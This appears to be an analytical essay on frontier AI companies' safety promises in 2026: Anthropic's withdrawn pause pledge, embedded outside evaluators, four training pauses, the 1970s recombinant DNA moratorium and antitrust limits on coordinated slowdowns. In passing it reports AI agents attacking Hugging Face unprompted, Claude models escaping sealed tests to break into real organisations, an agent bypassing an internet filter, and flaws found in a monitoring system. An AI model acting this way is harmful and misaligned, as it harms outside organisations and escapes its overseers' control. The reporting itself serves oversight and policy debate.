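Williams and Freund describe three choices for a company that can't meet its own conditions. It can pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later invoke an escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They were unhappy about Anthropic's decision at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because the risk reports and published safety goals make the company more transparent and partly compensate for the lost promise. They also think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise nobody will follow.

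Karnofsky argues that such a promise also does harm before anyone breaks it. Anthropic's policy would have required a damaging pause if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not that capable or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. He expects staff to be more honest about risk without the automatic pause. He also thinks withdrawing the promise at the last moment would have sent rivals a much worse signal. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a financial interest in the company's freedom to keep training models.

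Critics reply that Anthropic had benefited from people believing the promise. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, told a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter says that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that this may be partly true but says he has seen few specific examples.

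Thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to be open, and that no company should pause pointlessly just to keep its word. But he thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences, or its next promise will be less credible. He sees a pattern, because many people had understood Anthropic to say earlier that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

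A promise that a company can abandon may still constrain it. Suppose breaking a promise would cost a company $500 million in lost trust. It will keep a promise that requires $50 million of safeguards and abandon one that requires a pause costing $10 billion. Anthropic's policy seems to have worked this way. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on defences against misuse that the company would not otherwise have built. Critics who say such promises constrain nobody are right about the most expensive ones, which are also the ones that would matter most in a race. Each withdrawal can also leave the company with less trust to lose, making it willing to abandon its next promise to avoid a smaller expense.

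A company may also pause without having promised to. In April 2026, Thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly harmed its own interests by doing so. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which may qualify, though he might reasonably call it too short.

### What the withdrawals cost

Dropping the pledge mainly hurt Google's relations with its staff. The union representing some of its workers objected that the company had not consulted employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the change and partly because of Google's work for the Israeli government. No protest reached the scale of the one against Project Maven, and no major customer is known to have left.

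OpenAI's new principles attracted critical coverage, but no resignation or lost contract is publicly linked to them. A boycott called QuitGPT was under way at about the same time, but according to heise online, it objected to the company's close ties to US politics. Any customers who joined it are therefore not a consequence of OpenAI abandoning the promise to step aside. The April 2025 clause seems to have harmed OpenAI even less.

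Anthropic had the worst press. Thezvi found that almost all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat from its core safety promises, and Futurism suggested the company might be following its rivals. The company also lost credibility with people who had defended it. Jacob Coxon joined after the change and resigned in September over what he feared the company would do under pressure, so his resignation was not clearly a consequence of the change. Investors were evidently not put off, since the company sold shares nine months after it dropped the promise.

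## How rivals match costly commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that one company's restraint would only let less careful rivals set the pace. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless made another costly promise, to admit embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI matched it the same day. Matching means that one company publicly adopts a commitment because a rival has just made it. By December, both companies had begun to carry out the promise, but on very different terms.

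### Who promised and who only approved

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

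He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the essay set no limit on the company's pace.

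Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and only Altman promised anything. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk called a few days later for American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release. Because this was a proposal for joint action, it did not commit xAI to anything in the meantime.

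According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The evidence for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is a footnote in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites posts by Nadella, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk as calls to embed outside evaluators. Musk's post was only three words long, so being cited there doesn't show that a company had promised to admit outside evaluators.

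According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg responded without approving, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. Using cars as an analogy, he distinguished between giving up on better ones and declining to sell faster ones until they are safe.

### What the evaluators asked for

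The promise left "employee-like" undefined. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum tried to define it in a letter with more than 100 signatures. The signers wanted evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff, and to be able to publish their findings after time-limited redactions. They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and that no payment depend on what they find. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise, and to protect them against lawsuits or loss of funding over unflattering findings.

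Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, and so did Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter for focusing on imaginary dangers. People who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that outsiders should be able to inspect the companies. Some signers work for organisations that do such inspections, so they were partly setting terms for their own work.

The first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, fitted those terms badly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation.

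Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes much closer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

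Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. It worries that evaluators who work for several developers could carry its secrets to a rival. METR therefore keeps the six apart from its other staff, and even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

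Anthropic seems to have made concessions in the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

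### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, and gave each a defined question. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests alignment after training, and can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

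Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

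As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. This gap matters more than the missing Slack access. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but it got access to only a single training run. Even excellent access to one run shows very little about whether the company keeps its commitments.

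Goodfire's independence is also open to question. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire's managers preferred to sell their technology to several developers. Hoping to sell to the developers it assesses would give Goodfire a reason not to embarrass them. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

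### What has reached the public

| Company | Response to Amodei's essay | Agreements with embedded evaluators | Access | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the original promise | METR; early-stage work with SecureBio and Faculty | Close to that of its own risk teams, for METR | None known from the embedded team; METR published separate work on 5 November |
| OpenAI | Promised the same | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Selected models, data and staff for each question | None known under these agreements; a summary of an earlier pilot on 22 October |
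| Google | Support from Hassabis | None known | Took part in a METR pilot in early 2026 | METR's report on the pilot |
| Meta | No endorsement | None known | Took part in the same pilot | METR's report on the pilot |
| Microsoft | Supportive post by Nadella | None known | None known | None known |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | None known | None known | None known |

Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House accord, so each is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December. An auditor with far less than employee-like access could satisfy the accord.

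The two publications from inside Anthropic and OpenAI show how much the terms of a review matter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its system for monitoring agents. The researchers had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

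METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's models progressed as much on benchmarks over the past year as in the previous two years combined. Amodei called for slower progress during the period METR examined.

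Two weeks before selling shares to the public, Anthropic let an outsider publish a finding in tension with its chief executive's essay. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He also said that the study began well before the September promise of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The study is good evidence of what access can reveal, but not of what that promise has achieved.

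### Why OpenAI matched this promise

Altman's reply is unusually clear evidence of influence between companies. He answered within the day and copied the first step of Amodei's plan. However, he copied a phrase whose meaning the company could decide later.

Suppose a company expects that refusing a rival's challenge would cost it $100 million in lost recruits and political goodwill. Admitting evaluators would cost it $300 million on the evaluators' full terms and $30 million on narrower ones. The company would refuse to match a promise that spelled out the full terms, but it would match a vague one and then negotiate narrower terms. Vagueness thus helps a costly promise spread, but it also lets the company that matches it reduce the cost. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning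 developer has intellectual property to protect.

OpenAI also had some idea of what working with evaluators would involve. Besides the summer pilot, it had joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But Google and Meta had the same experience and made no such promise in September, so familiarity can't fully explain OpenAI's promise.

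Every company also faced public alarm and the prospect of regulation. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to embed evaluators. OpenAI endorsed the bill three days after Altman's promise. A company that expects a duty to become law gives up little by accepting it early. These pressures help explain why the promises came in September, but they don't explain why only one rival made one.

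OpenAI differed from the others mainly in being the subject of the essay. Its agents had carried out the attack that Amodei used as his main example, and it was his closest competitor, so silence from Altman would have been conspicuous. Musk, Hassabis and Nadella could express approval without doing anything more. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since it rests on one case of matching.

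Amodei (2026) thinks such pressure also works through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He names no examples, and thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. This process would also take weeks or months, so it can't explain a same-day reply.

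OpenAI's account had changed by November. Its announcement said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, which goes further than OpenAI's words. California sued the company over loss-of-control incidents that same week, but the lawsuit can't have prompted the contracts because, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising them. By citing the accord instead of Altman's promise, OpenAI measured itself against a less demanding standard.

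### Four pauses in 2026

Both companies could promise evaluators without slowing down. Pausing is a much harder test of whether rivals will match each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work twice in 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; a larger training run waited longer | The attack on Hugging Face | The larger run restarted on 28 August |
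| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably its own models' break-ins during such evaluations | No date known |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | Open-ended | An agent that got round internet restrictions during training | When OpenAI was confident in new safeguards; no date known |
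| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next Claude model | At least six weeks | No single incident | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's first pause followed its own failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped some work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

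*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the measures Anthropic took that month. They came soon after OpenAI's but were probably a response to Anthropic's own incidents. In late July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and broken into real organisations. It then stopped the kind of test in which that had happened, whereas a company imitating OpenAI would more likely have stopped what OpenAI stopped.

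OpenAI's September pause came within two weeks of Altman's agreement with Amodei, but press reports point to a more immediate cause in the behavior of OpenAI's own models. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past the company's internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Altman's public support for pacing may have made it easier to stop, since carrying on would have been awkward.

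Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four without an obvious incident behind it. In his second essay, Amodei presents the company's recent steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. METR's finding that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research had appeared earlier that month. The delay came about two months after OpenAI's second pause, too late to look like a reply to it.

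No rival has publicly announced that it slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic did. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model, but he cited Meta's own safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. METR's data from Anthropic cover the weeks around both of OpenAI's pauses and show no general slowdown, but they compare one year with the next, so a slowdown of a few weeks might not show up. OpenAI responded to the November delay by calling for shared standards, not by delaying anything itself.

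A short pause gives rivals little reason to join in. If a head start is worth as much as in Gan's model, falling six weeks behind would lower a developer's chance of beating an evenly matched rival from 50 to about 47 percent. Anthropic could bear that loss, but its rivals gained slightly by not pausing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once jointly paused some research on recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s they had learned to make it by joining DNA from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that it could turn a harmless laboratory microbe into one that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium.

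In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and from experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the central technique and were giving up experiments they could have done themselves.

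Scientists observed the pause for about seven months, and no clear breach is known. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that the most dangerous should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

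AI companies share one of the conditions that made this work. There are few frontier developers, and some of the people asking for restraint run them. In other respects, restraint was much easier for the biologists.

The biologists depended on public funders. Britain's Medical Research Council told the scientists it supported to observe the moratorium, and an American who ignored it risked losing the NIH's goodwill. Frontier developers raise their money from investors, who have seldom made slowing down a condition of funding. The biologists also asked for very little. A laboratory could give up two kinds of experiment and continue the rest of its work, whereas a developer that stops training its best model interrupts its main business. Everyone knew that a conference would soon review the moratorium, so nobody was agreeing to wait indefinitely.

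Commercial interests had only begun to matter. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but nobody yet had a product to sell. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A year later, researchers in San Francisco who were racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. This didn't breach the moratorium, which had ended by then, but it suggests that biologists would have found it harder to hold back once a valuable prize was within reach, as it already is for AI developers.

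### When slowing down together may be illegal

AI developers have to consider competition law, which the biologists had little reason to fear because they weren't companies agreeing to limit what they sold. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long condemned agreements to restrict output, and a promise by several companies to train fewer or weaker models can look like one.

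A company acting alone has much less to worry about. OpenAI could pause for two weeks, and Altman could match the promise of embedded evaluators, without any agreement with Anthropic. Each company signs its own contracts with evaluators. But a limit on pace is most attractive when everyone adopts it together, which helps explain why a rival has matched the first step of Amodei's plan but not the second.

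Competition law poses a particular problem for conditional commitments, because a public offer to slow down if rivals do resembles an invitation to restrict output. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal terms on which a price war could end. Regulators might be more lenient toward an offer made for safety reasons, but a cautious lawyer would still advise against making it.

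A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competing on price. The engineers had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they couldn't defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar point about AI, telling Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at why the parties made it. He thinks the companies would have faced less legal risk if they had talked about developing joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

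Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output overall. He thinks the law already protects restrictions that a legitimate collaboration needs. Agreeing to do too little about safety can also be illegal. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

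*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how developers might work together by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing technical warnings is the easiest to defend, because American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release timing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that competition law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it.

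The existing antitrust protections were not written for a slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and can spare participants the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. An agreement to do less research also fits poorly under a law meant to encourage more of it. Regulators have withdrawn their broader 2000 guidance on how competitors may collaborate and asked for comments on a replacement, according to a Mercatus Center submission.

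Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. OpenAI seems to want less. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

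The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. New rules could keep challengers out, while the exemption would let established companies stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver. They have a point, since companies could describe a cartel in the same terms as a safety agreement. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only named safety measures, expired after a fixed time, and required a government official or an independent evaluator to attend the discussions.

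Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. In a detailed request, the companies would have to say what they would stop, for how long and who would check.

A law that limited every developer's pace would avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not be making an agreement with each other. They may also lobby together for such a law, since American courts protect joint appeals to government even when the result would reduce competition. Amodei's second essay moves in this direction by proposing legislation. But Trump has rejected a slowdown. Until he changes his mind or Congress acts without his support, each developer can slow down without legal risk only if it acts alone.
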